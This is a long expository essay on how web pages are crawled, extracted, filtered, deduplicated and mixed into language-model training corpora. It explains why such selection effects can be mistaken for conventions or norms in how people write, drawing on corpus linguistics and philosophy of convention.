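# Mistaking the effects of corpus selection and filtering for how people write

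## How web pages become training text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, most of which comes from the web. Engineers collect part of the web, strip the pages down to plain text and discard most of the result before training. Someone who studies the remaining text, or the output of a model trained on it, can mistake an effect of this selection for a fact about how people write.

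Suppose a researcher searches a training corpus for "I" and "my", finds fewer than she expected, and concludes that people on the web seldom write in the first person. A filter may have given such pages lower scores and removed some of them. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. School-newspaper opinion pieces scored about five percentage points lower if they contained a first- or second-person pronoun, at equal topic and length. A difference that small would not exclude every such page, and how many it removes depends on the cutoff. But the researcher counted only pages that the filter kept, so her count alone can't show how often people write in the first person. The shortage she found may be a selection effect, a regularity that exists because some texts stayed in the corpus at higher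 rates than others.

### What a language model learns

*Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) explains language modelling to beginners as predicting the next word in a sequence, an idea decades old. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far) over the pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which the model first learns. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus, and text outside the corpus does not enter the formula.

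Suppose that in the text people wrote, "On Saturday" is followed by "I" half the time and by "the" the other half. A filter then removes half of the pages containing "On Saturday I" and no others. In the remaining text, "I" follows "On Saturday" one time in three, so a perfectly trained model will give it a probability of one third. Neither a bigger model nor more text from the same filter would correct this.

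Real corpora show the same dependence. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained the same small model design separately on seven corpora drawn from one web archive. They compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model's prediction leaves open, so lower is better. On each corpus, the model trained on it did better than the other six, sometimes by a wide margin. On fresh text from DCLM-Baseline, for example, the model trained on that corpus had a perplexity of 32.3, while the model trained on the more schoolbook-like FineWeb-Edu had 57.2.

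### One blog post on its way into a corpus

Suppose a woman in Cardiff writes 600 words on her blog about her grandmother's funeral. The post contains a few sentences of Welsh, one swear word and the full text of two hymns.

Before a post can become training text, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, has to reach it. Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that later filters cannot recover a post the crawler never reached.

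Text extraction turns the saved page into plain text by removing menus, advertisements and footers, and sometimes captions or comments. It can also alter the text it keeps. Mansour and Heckel noticed that the extraction tool behind DCLM-Baseline very often puts a blank line between sentences, so a writer's paragraphs might be split into single sentences.

Language identification automatically labels each page's language, usually with a confidence score and a cutoff. FineWeb, a large open corpus, keeps a page only if its English score is at least 0.65, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later corpus built on FineWeb. The Welsh sentences could lower the post's score below that cutoff.

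Rule-based filters count things such as words, symbols and repeated lines. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets out to improve a conventional set of rules that removes any page of fifty words or fewer. The funeral post would pass this length test, but a two-line notice of the time and place of the service would not.

A quality classifier is a model that scores documents by how closely they resemble texts chosen as good examples, or by a rating it has learned from another model. If the rating is for educational value, a personal page about a funeral will probably score low. But being personal doesn't necessarily count against a page. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of web pages on which people and organisations describe themselves, found to its authors' surprise that quality and English-language filters mostly let through pages by individuals more readily than pages by organisations.

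A toxicity filter removes abusive, profane or sexual text, and one with a strict word list removes a whole post for a single swear word. Builders may also use a scoring service such as the Perspective API, which *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) used to flag profane, toxic and sexually explicit text. Toxicity filtering overlaps with quality filtering. In *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), the people who labelled examples for a quality classifier were told to count any text with profane language as low quality, whatever its other merits.

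Deduplication removes texts or passages that are identical or nearly so. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, marks repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (about eighty words) for deletion, keeping at least one copy of each. It also deletes short stretches of text between two marked passages. If a woman's post quotes hymns with a sentence of her own between them, the pipeline may delete her sentence along with the hymns.

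Mixing determines how much each kind of surviving text counts in training after web pages are combined with scientific papers, code and encyclopedias. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) explains that a filter assigns each text a zero or a one, while mixing can assign any whole number. *Olmo 3* gives an example in which the lowest-scoring 40% of the text is dropped and the highest-scoring 5% appears seven times. Her post could pass every filter and still count only once, while a chemistry lesson counts seven times.

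The order of the steps differs slightly between pipelines. *Olmo 3*, for instance, identifies language after applying most of the filtering rules, and many pipelines run the quality classifier after deduplication. The general design hardly varies. *FLUX* (2026), which proposes a new pipeline, describes the existing ones as largely the same at the core.

### Common Crawl and the corpora made from it

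Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived web pages since 2008 and now releases a new crawl about once a month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, including 0.7 billion at addresses no earlier crawl had visited. In this report, an unfiltered crawl is web text as collected, before any filtering or deduplication. Even an unfiltered crawl is a sample, partly because publishers can opt out. Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal requests it has received.

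The best-known corpora from this archive differ mainly in how their makers judged which text was good. C4 (Google), RefinedWeb (Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi) and FineWeb (Hugging Face) rely on language identification, rules and deduplication. FineWeb is the largest of them, at 15 trillion tokens. Dolma, a three-trillion-token collection from the Allen Institute for AI, combines web pages with academic publications, code, books and encyclopedic text. Its web part also uses a light filter that compares pages with Wikipedia.

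FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline go further and use a quality classifier as the last filter. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how a language model, Llama 3, rated 460,000 web pages for educational quality from 0 to 5. A smaller classifier was trained to reproduce these ratings and then scored all of FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. DCLM-Baseline uses a different standard of quality. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that the DCLM-Baseline classifier was trained on OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and on popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple words. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) puts the original pool at 240 trillion tokens, so the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline are about one in sixty.

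A reader sampling these corpora would notice very little of this. Mansour and Heckel asked two machine-learning researchers to study samples of C4 and FineWeb and then tell passages of one from the other. The researchers were right 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A small trained classifier was right 88% of the time. It could also identify whether a passage came from C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb about three times out of four, although all three corpora were made from the same archive by nearly the same steps. Some of the difference may come from crawl dates rather than filters, since C4 uses a single month of 2019 and FineWeb uses many years of crawls.

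Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3, is a current corpus with every stage documented. It draws on 104 crawls up to the end of 2024. Its web part shrank as follows.

| Stage | Documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawls | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After blocklists, rules and language identification | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After deduplication | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
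| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The 98.8% drop from the first line to the last includes many repeated copies, so it overstates how much of what people wrote was removed. Crawlers visit the same page repeatedly, and each visit adds a document to the first line. Exact copies alone made up two thirds of what remained after the rules and language identification. The last drop, from 9.7 to 3.15 billion, happened partly because the builders wanted a mix of about six trillion tokens and chose to fill some of it with repeats of high-scoring text.

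*CuraWeb*, which Li and colleagues built at the Chinese company Meituan, gives a better idea of the loss among distinct pages, because exact copies were removed early. Removing them cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, of which 6.4 billion, or about 15%, were left before the final sampling. How much text survives also depends on filter settings that few people look at. A traditional set of rules would have kept 32.6% of the documents that reached the rule-based filtering stage. Li and colleagues kept 87.3% of the same documents by loosening the thresholds and exempting mathematics, science and code.

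Builders mostly decide how to select and filter text by training models on rival versions of a corpus and comparing test scores. *SmolLM2* did this with FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. FineWeb-Edu gave better results on tests of school and university knowledge, and DCLM-Baseline did better on two tests of common sense. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM-Baseline nearly matched the better of the two on most tests. Such tests are useful for building a capable model, but they don't measure whether the text represents the people who write on the web. A corpus can score very well on them even if it heavily favors a few subjects. When Li and colleagues sorted 50 million documents from FineWeb-Edu into 26 subject categories, the three largest made up 48.2% of the total, compared with 26.5% in their own corpus.

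It is not settled whether heavy filtering always improves models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained long enough, did better on an unfiltered pool than on any of five filtered versions. The pools held at most 10 billion tokens, though, so the results may not carry over to corpora of trillions. Developers still filter their data, and they often rely on filtering done by others. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a model whose whole training run was published, draws about 80% of its pretraining text from the web and relies on the quality filtering already applied to DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. The blog posts it learns from were therefore selected by classifiers that a few teams built in 2024, which reflect those teams' judgements of quality.

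All of this comes from builders who publish their methods. The makers of closed models, who sell or offer access but keep the training data to themselves, mostly do not. According to Paris, the web text of the GPT and Llama models has the same base of filtered Common Crawl data. *The FineWeb Datasets* mentions that Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 used ratings of educational quality on datasets that are not public. Outsiders have little else to go on except the open pipelines, which may be a good guide to the steps in closed ones but leave the thresholds and mixtures a guess.

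### Base models, post-training and the three candidate sources

A base model has finished pretraining but has not been trained to act as an assistant. It continues text, so when given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further training on example dialogues, human preferences between answers, or rewards for correct results. The chatbots most people know are post-trained models.

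A habit in a model's output could come from any of three sources, and the output would look the same in each case. Authors may write that way, the selection of texts may have made the habit more common in the corpus than it is among authors, or later training may have introduced or strengthened it. For example, an assistant may hardly ever tell a story in the first person because people seldom do so in the relevant kind of text, because a filter removed the pages where they did, or because the people who compared answers during post-training preferred impersonal ones.

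The sources can also work together, and they are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. After its main pretraining, Olmo 3's base model went through a further stage of 100 billion tokens. About 14 billion of these were instructions with answers or worked-out chains of reasoning, which the builders included partly to prepare the model for post-training. So a model called "base" has already seen a good deal of assistant-like text. Selection can introduce the same influence even earlier. The builders added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, to the examples of good text for Dolma 3's quality classifier. Web pages that resemble such conversations presumably score higher, so a habit that seems to come from post-training may have entered the model through the choice of web pages.

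## Convention, habit or selection effect

A researcher has to decide what she is claiming about writers before she asks whether they or a filter produced a regularity. Suppose nearly every recipe in a corpus lists the ingredients before the method. She might claim that cooks choose this order because readers expect it, that cooks think a recipe ought to have it, or only that most recipes have it. These claims need different evidence, and all of them could be wrong if a filter discarded recipes arranged differently.

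### Conventions and social norms

David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), treated language use as a coordination problem. In a coordination problem, people gain by fitting their choices together, and more than one way would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner and like two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's, equally well. Each mainly wants to be where the other is. If they have always met at Luigi's, each has a good reason to go there again.

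Lewis defined a convention as a regularity R in what the members of a population do in some recurring situation, where five things are common knowledge among them. (Everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.)

1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow R.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in about the same way.
4. Everyone wants all to follow R, as long as no more than one person breaks it.
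5. Everyone would want the same for some alternative, R′, if people followed that instead, and nobody could follow both at once.

The fifth clause requires conventions to be arbitrary. A cook could give each quantity in the step that uses it, and readers used to that would manage just as well. Lewis's final version replaces "everyone" with "almost everyone", but critics still find the definition too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Tyler Burge, in which an isolated people believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argues that their language is still conventional, although they know of no alternative.

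A looser definition is enough for work on corpora. A convention is a regularity that writers follow partly because they expect other writers and readers to share it. For example, putting the ingredients first in a recipe is a convention if recipe writers would change the order after learning that readers now looked for quantities in the steps.

A social norm also involves what people think others ought to do. Cristina Bicchieri defines it in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it, and perhaps will punish them if they don't. Bicchieri uses the term only for situations in which people have something to gain by breaking the rule. Food bloggers probably have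 something to gain by not crediting a borrowed recipe, since leaving out the credit is less work and makes the recipe look like their own, but they give up nothing by listing the ingredients first.

The boundary is not sharp. Bicchieri observes that a dress code can be a passing fashion in an office and a strict norm in a gang, depending on what the members expect of one another. Spelling probably began as a convention, but many readers now think less of a writer who misspells words.

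Even careful counting of texts gives evidence only about what people do. Both definitions also involve what people expect and prefer, which counts don't show. Bicchieri adds that a norm can exist when hardly anyone acts on it. She cites a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favor in return. An observer who counted returned favors would have found few, yet the norm of returning them explains why the Ik worked at night.

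Prohibitions are even harder to identify. Bicchieri points out that when people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to observe, and that an observer has to find out what people believe to tell whether the prohibition or something else explains the absence. In a filtered corpus, the filter may explain it. If a collection of forum posts contains no swearing, the members may have disapproved of it, or a word list may have removed every post that contained any.

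### Habits, topics and a question for each explanation

Many regularities don't depend on what people expect of one another. Bicchieri's example of a shared habit is wearing a coat in the Pittsburgh winter, which people would do whatever their neighbors wore. Similarly, people who review restaurants on their phones may write briefly because typing on a small screen is tiresome. A regularity that comes from topic doesn't even require a shared habit. Recipes contain more numbers than film reviews because cooking requires amounts and times, so a corpus with many recipes will contain many numbers even though nobody has adopted a numerical style.

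Unlike the other explanations, a selection effect gives no information about the writers, because it arises only when some texts were more likely than others to stay in the corpus. Each explanation can be tested with a question whose answer should be yes if the explanation is right.

| Explanation | Test question |
|---|---|
| Convention | Would writers stop if they expected other writers and readers to do something else? |
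| Social norm | Would writers stop if they believed that nobody thought they ought to do it? |
| Shared habit | Would writers carry on whatever others did or thought? |
| Accident of topic | Would it disappear if the same people wrote about something else? |
| Selection effect | Would it disappear if the corpus held every text that people wrote? |

The first question to ask is whether the regularity would disappear if the corpus included the texts that were left out. If so, there is nothing about the writers to explain. Often it would only shrink. A convention that 70% of recipe writers follow might reach 95% in a corpus whose filter favored tidy pages. The convention would be real, but the corpus would overstate how common it is. Nobody can collect every text, but a corpus builder who saves the rejected pages can compare them with the ones that were kept.

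### Whose writing the claim covers

"Every text that people wrote" also needs limits, since recipes, love letters and tax returns would give different answers. The reference population is the writers, occasions and period that a claim is meant to cover, such as amateur cooks in Britain posting recipes online between 2015 and 2020. Even a trillion words of American news would not show how those cooks write. Douglas Biber argued in *Representativeness in Corpus Design* (1993) that researchers typically focus most on sample size, but should first define the target population and choose a sampling method.

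*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a variety of language as a population of texts marked off by circumstances outside the text: the social background of the people who produced it, the situation in which they did so, and the period. One example is twentieth-century Scottish novels by women. A corpus is a sample from such a population. It is representative if findings from it generalize to the variety it is supposed to stand for, according to Leech's 1991 definition, which is quoted for students in *Unit 2 Representativeness, balance and sampling*.

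Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) found little consensus among statisticians or corpus linguists on what "representative" means. They list ten meanings in use, including a miniature of the population, a collection of typical cases, and data that people think well of. Researchers also don't reliably say how they chose their texts. *Recent trends in corpus design and reporting*, a review of published corpus studies, finds that many leave out the sampling method or even the number of texts, including for new corpora.

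Even when real people wrote the texts in a corpus, the way the texts were gathered must fit the conclusion someone wants to draw from them. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) makes this point about collections of prompts to chatbots. The conversations in WildChat are genuine, but they come from people whom researchers had offered access to an assistant, and who may differ from other users.

A claim about how people write can also concern the text they produce or the text they read, and these may differ greatly. Suppose a town's newspaper prints an article that 20,000 people read, and on the same day residents send 20,000 emails with one reader each. The article is one text in 20,001 but accounts for half of the reading. If the article uses "the Council has resolved" and the emails use "they've decided", formal wording is very rare in what the town writes but as common as informal wording in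 what it reads. A training corpus matches neither count, because it may hold one copy of a page that millions have read and several copies of a page that hardly anyone has read.

How common a habit looks also depends on whether you count posts or writers. If one enthusiast writes 1,000 posts on a forum and 99 others write one each, a habit that only she has can appear in 91% of the posts, even though she is 1% of the writers.

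### How unequal retention changes a share

With the reference population settled, the effect of a filter on a single feature is a matter of arithmetic. Let p(x) be the share of texts in the population that have feature x. Let r(x) be the retention rate for those texts, which is the share of them that the filter keeps, and let R be the average retention rate over all texts. Then the share of kept texts that have the feature is

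p(x | kept) = p(x) r(x) / R.

A filter can change how common a feature is in a corpus without any change in how people write. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pages contain a first-person pronoun, and a filter keeps 5% of those pages and 20% of the other 400 (these rates are invented). It keeps 30 pages with a pronoun and 80 without, or 11% of all pages. By Bayes' rule, the share of kept pages with a pronoun is 0.60 × 0.05 / 0.11, or about 27%, down from 60% before filtering.

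The same calculation is simpler with odds, the number of texts that have the feature for each one that lacks it. Selection multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two retention rates. The odds before filtering are 600 to 400, or 1.5, and multiplying by 5/20 gives 0.375, which is again 27%. Retention rates of 25% and 100% would have had the same effect, so the amount of text a filter discards is a poor guide to how much it distorts the shares. A filter that discarded 99% of pages at random would leave every share roughly unchanged.

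Small differences in how often filters keep certain pages compound when a page has to pass several filters. Suppose 60% of pages contain the pronoun "I", and each of three filters keeps those pages at 80% of the rate for other pages. The odds that a page contains "I" then fall from 1.5 to about 0.77, and the share of pages containing it falls to 43%. This can happen even if no filter checks for pronouns, for example when a filter removes short pages and people tend to write "I" on short pages.

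Someone who has only the finished corpus can't tell from a count alone how common a feature was in the population. A share of about 27% could come from a feature of 60% of pages that the filter kept at a quarter of the rate of other pages, of 27% that it kept at the same rate, or of 9% that it kept at four times the rate. But she can work out how uneven the selection must have been to mislead her. Suppose 95% of the recipes in a corpus put the ingredients first. If only half of the recipes in the population did so, the whole process must have kept them at nineteen times the rate of others. If she can show that the selection was far less uneven than that, she can conclude that most recipes in the population put the ingredients first.

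The calculation fails if some kind of text had no chance of being included. Then r(x) is zero, and the corpus would look the same whether such texts were rare or common. *Measuring GEO Visibility* uses the usual name, positivity or overlap, for the requirement that every part of the population has some chance of inclusion. It adds that finding no examples in a limited sample doesn't prove that the chance was zero. Reweighting can undo some selection by giving more weight to texts that a filter seldom keeps, but it can't recover kinds of text that the filter removed entirely.

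### Relations that exist only among kept texts

Selection can also create a relation between two features that are unrelated in the population, which statisticians call Berkson's paradox. Suppose half of all pages contain a joke, half contain a list of sources, and having one doesn't make the other more or less likely. Out of a hundred pages, 25 then have both, 25 have only a joke, 25 have only sources, and 25 have neither. If a filter keeps only the pages with at least one of the two, 75 remain. Half of the remaining pages with a joke have sources, compared with all of those without one.

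Suppose a filter keeps any page that has a joke or sources, and it keeps 75 pages out of 100. Of the 50 kept pages with a joke, half have sources. All 25 kept pages without a joke have sources, because the filter discards pages with neither. A researcher who saw only the kept pages might conclude that writers who don't joke make up for it with references. If she had the discarded pages too, she would find sources on 25 of the 50 pages without a joke, the same rate as on the pages with one.

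Language models can learn a dependence between things that are independent in the world, as McMilin (2022) describes in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) traces this to how the dataset is made, since it includes only selected texts.

A filter can make two unrelated features look related if one feature changes a page's chances of being kept by a different proportion depending on whether the page has the other. Two separate filters, one dropping half of the pages with jokes and the other dropping half of the pages with sources, make both features rarer but leave them unrelated. A classifier that gives points for both features and applies a single cutoff to the total does create a false relation, because a page that already has enough points for its jokes gains nothing from its sources. Quality classifiers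 apply a cutoff to a single score, so when two good qualities seem to exclude each other in a filtered corpus, the pattern may come from the filter.

### When people do the selecting

In the cases so far, a program selected the texts, and the writers knew nothing about it. Editors and readers also select texts, and writers often know this, which makes the test questions harder to apply.

A newspaper's house style might require "per cent" in two words. If a reporter writes "percent", a copy editor corrects it and the paper still publishes the article. No articles are removed, so a corpus of everything the paper ever printed would show the same regularity, although a corpus of reporters' drafts might not. The regularity in published articles therefore comes from house style, not selection. House style is a convention among the staff, or a norm if they would reproach a colleague for ignoring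 it. It would be a mistake to use the published spelling as evidence of how journalists write when nobody corrects them.

Suppose a corpus builder keeps only pages that members of a forum linked to and other members voted for, and most of these pages have a number in the title ("Nine ways to save money on heating"). If such titles are much rarer among the links that got no votes, the difference is a selection effect. It is also evidence about the voters, but it doesn't show that they think titles should have numbers, since people vote for things they merely enjoy. If writers notice what gets votes and start putting numbers in their titles because they expect readers to want them, the practice becomes a convention and will also appear in links that got no votes. The builder therefore needs those links to tell a selection effect from a convention.

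An editor's rejections can have an even larger effect. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 essays, 300 of them in the first person, and its editor accepts 2% of those and 10% of the rest. She prints 6 first-person essays and 70 others, so the first-person share falls from 30% of submissions to 8% of the magazine. This may reflect a social norm about what deserves publication. By Bicchieri's conditions, such a norm exists if enough contributors know the rule and would follow it because they believe that others do and that they are expected to, with rejection as the penalty for breaking it. The printed essays can't show whether these conditions hold, and the editor may have rejected the first-person essays for being too long. In either case, the magazine is poor evidence of how its contributors write essays, let alone how most people do.

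Some contributors will have studied the magazine and removed the first person from their essays before submitting them. Their essays would lack it even if the editor printed every submission, so by the test question this part of the regularity is not a selection effect. That seems right, because these people do write impersonally for this magazine, although they may write differently to their friends.

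A blogger who posted in 2012 could not have been following a rule that engineers built into a quality classifier in 2024. If impersonal posts from 2012 dominate a corpus because such a classifier selected them, their prevalence reflects the engineers' standard rather than a norm among bloggers.

### Whether "how people write" means anything

A sceptic could object that all of this compares a corpus with a neutral one that nobody has. Every collection depends on what someone chose to publish, archive or copy, and Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus is general-purpose. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette wrote in 2003 that many of the collections researchers call corpora are not samples. The complete published works of Jane Austen, for instance, represent only themselves. If no corpus is neutral, the sceptic could say, then "how people write" has no meaning, and calling a corpus distorted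 only means that it differs from some other corpus.

No corpus is neutral, but the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow, because a claim can be true or false of a stated population whatever the state of the corpora. For example, either most of the recipes that British amateurs posted in 2018 put the ingredients first or they don't, even if nobody ever collected them. Counting the semicolons in Austen's published works can settle a claim about her published use of them, because those works are the whole population, but it can't settle a claim about other novelists of her time.

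Grieve and colleagues go further, arguing that every corpus represents some variety of language, the smallest one that includes all its texts, though it may represent that variety badly. In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, Trott draws the practical lesson that a builder who doesn't choose a variety ends up with whatever text was available and can't say what mixture it contains.

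Grieve and colleagues define varieties of language by circumstances outside the text, but a quality classifier sorts pages by the text itself. Filtering a corpus therefore does not necessarily make it a good sample of its own variety, such as "educational web English". The pages in FineWeb-Edu come from many kinds of writer and occasion. The smallest variety that includes them all may be as broad as English on the web, and they are a very uneven sample of that.

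The sceptic is right that "how people write" is not specific enough by itself. The answer depends on whether we measure text produced or text read, and whether we count people or pages, and no fact about language makes one of these choices correct. Stating the population removes that difficulty, but the answer may still be impossible to find. For example, there are facts about how people wrote notes to their neighbors in 2010, but most of those notes were never online and are now gone.

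## Which pages and parts of pages get collected

Crawlers may never fetch writing that people put online. Common Crawl's database of known addresses held 25 billion entries in August 2023, but each monthly crawl fetched only about three billion pages. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer about how they choose which pages to fetch.

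### How Common Crawl chooses addresses

Since 2017 the choice has depended mostly on harmonic centrality, a score for how close a domain (such as bbc.co.uk) is to all other domains when one follows links. The score of a domain x is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x),

where the sum runs over every other domain y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain with no path to x adds nothing. Suppose three blogs link to a gardening site, and four more blogs link only to those three. The gardening site scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. A personal site whose only link comes from a friend's blog, which nobody links to, scores 1.

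A higher score makes a domain more likely to enter a crawl and raises the number of pages the crawler may take from it. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides by one of the organisation's engineers, gives limits for 2022 ranging from 35 million addresses for the top domains to 1,000 for the lowest-ranked. When Allison asked about the current method in the mailing-list thread *URL seeds?* (Allison, 2024), Nagel replied that only weights and thresholds had changed.

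Well-linked sites therefore supply more pages, but not necessarily a larger share of their own pages. A blog with 300 posts fits within the lowest limit, while a site with 100 million pages can have about a third of them in any one crawl. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, because its crawler obeys site owners' restrictions and tries not to overload their servers. The crawler learns of addresses from links and sitemaps, the lists of pages that some sites publish, so it may never find an obscure page that appears in neither.

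Nobody knows what share of the web this step keeps. Behrendt (2022) asked the mailing list in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh answered that the web has no total size, since servers create many pages on request. Greg Lindahl added that he had once tried and failed to measure how good another search engine's crawling choices were.

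The crawler also requests pages in English, from Virginia, so a multilingual site may return its English version. The archive may then contain, for example, an English translation of what a German firm's staff wrote.

### Pages that disappear

A page also has to be online when the crawler visits. For the Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) sampled about 91,000 pages from Common Crawl's archive for each year from 2013 to 2023 and checked in October and November 2023 whether each page still existed. They counted a page as gone only if its domain no longer worked or the server returned one of nine error codes, so a page whose text had changed completely still counted as present.

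| Year of the crawl | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone by autumn 2023 | 38% | 35% | 31% | 30% | 26% | 31% | 32% | 27% | 22% | 15% | 8% |

Over all years a quarter of the pages had gone, 16% from sites that still worked and 9% along with their whole site.

Chapekis and colleagues found at least one broken link on 23% of news pages, on 21% of government pages and in the references of 54% of Wikipedia articles. These pages had all survived, so the figures don't show how fast news or government pages disappear. The closest figure to a loss rate by type of writer comes from Twitter, where 18% of nearly five million tweets from spring 2023 were no longer public by mid-June. Among tweets from accounts that still had the default profile picture, more than half were no longer public.

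When some kinds of web pages disappear faster than others, researchers can mistake the loss for a change in style. Suppose half of the pages online in 2013 came from forums and personal sites and half from institutions, and that ten years later 50% of the first group and 26% of the second had disappeared. Total loss would be 38%, as in the Pew sample, and forums and personal sites would make up 40% of the remaining pages. If they still accounted for half of new pages in 2023, a researcher who sorted the pages still online by date would see informal writing rise from 40% to 50% over the decade, even though nobody had changed how they wrote.

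The two loss rates in this example are invented. Chapekis and colleagues did not measure how fast forums and personal sites disappear, or the style of the pages they sampled. The pages that survive from an early year may well be more formal than that year's writing as a whole, but this is an inference from page survival.

The overall loss rate limits how wrong the researcher can be. Suppose 30% of the surviving 2013 pages contain a contraction such as "don't", and 40% of the surviving 2023 pages do. With 38% of the 2013 pages missing, the original share was between 19% (if no lost page had a contraction) and 57% (if every lost page had one). For 2023, with 8% missing, the range is 37% to 45%. The share could therefore have fallen despite the apparent rise, but only if the lost 2013 pages were very unlike the surviving ones.

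How much the disappearance of old pages affects a corpus depends on when its pages were crawled. C4 can include a page from 2009 only if it was still online in 2019, whereas FineWeb's older crawls can include pages that have since gone offline.

### Sites that turn crawlers away

Other pages stay online but drop out of later crawls because site owners stop allowing crawlers to fetch them. Owners mostly do this with robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site each named crawler may fetch. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl obeys it.

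Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, traced these files back to 2016 for about 14,000 domains in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Restrictions rose sharply in mid-2023, after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers names that owners could block. By April 2024, domains with 5–7% of the text in these corpora completely barred at least one of the crawlers studied, up from about 1% a year earlier. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to 20–33%. News sites restricted crawlers most. Those that barred a crawler held nearly 45% of the news text from the largest domains, up from 3% in 2023. Forums and social media also added to the rise.

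These figures overstate how much text Common Crawl lost, because a site can block OpenAI and still allow Common Crawl. In the largest C4 domains, 25.9% of the text came from sites that blocked OpenAI and 13.3% from sites that blocked Common Crawl.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 9.5% of the million most visited sites blocked Common Crawl by September 2025. It reports rates by kind of site for OpenAI's training crawler, which more than 14% of news and entertainment sites blocked, but only 4% of shopping sites. Among news outlets, 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) also found blocking less common on misinformation sites than on reputable news sites.

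Ordinary sites rarely opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites under five European country domains in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, and popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Many owners had not made the choice themselves. Shoptet, a shop-building platform, accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs through a default setting. The setting marks a shop's pages as off-limits for AI training but doesn't stop crawlers from collecting them. If a corpus builder honors the opt-out, one company's default could remove thousands of small shops from the corpus.

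Blocking Common Crawl doesn't remove the copies it already has. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from the same pages. A researcher who compares a 2019 crawl with a 2025 crawl could therefore mistake the loss of newspapers from the crawl for a decline in the use of newspaper style.

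It is clearer which sites left the crawls than whether their leaving changed the style of the crawled text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored 10,000 passages from each FineWeb release since 2015 for educational value. The share of text that would qualify for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, so the withdrawals had not visibly lowered it. They also compared which words occur together on partisan and balanced sites, but pairs such as "climate" and "change" reflect topic more than style.

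### Which parts of a page count as writing

Site owners can also keep crawlers away from parts of a page. Nagel shows the robots.txt file of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, which disallows the addresses that load readers' comments. A crawler that obeys the file collects the article without the comments. Common Crawl also cuts off any page after one megabyte, which could remove the end of a long discussion.

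Text extraction then determines how much of the stored page becomes text. Common Crawl keeps the HTML (the code a browser uses to build the page) and also offers a plain-text version. According to Nagel, this version still contains menus, headers and footers. Other tools try to keep only the main text. Here is what the two approaches might extract from a short invented recipe page.

| Part of the page | Text | All text | Main text only |
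|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | Home Recipes About Contact | kept | dropped |
| Title | Leek soup | kept | kept |
| Table | 3 leeks, 50 g butter, 1 litre stock | kept | dropped |
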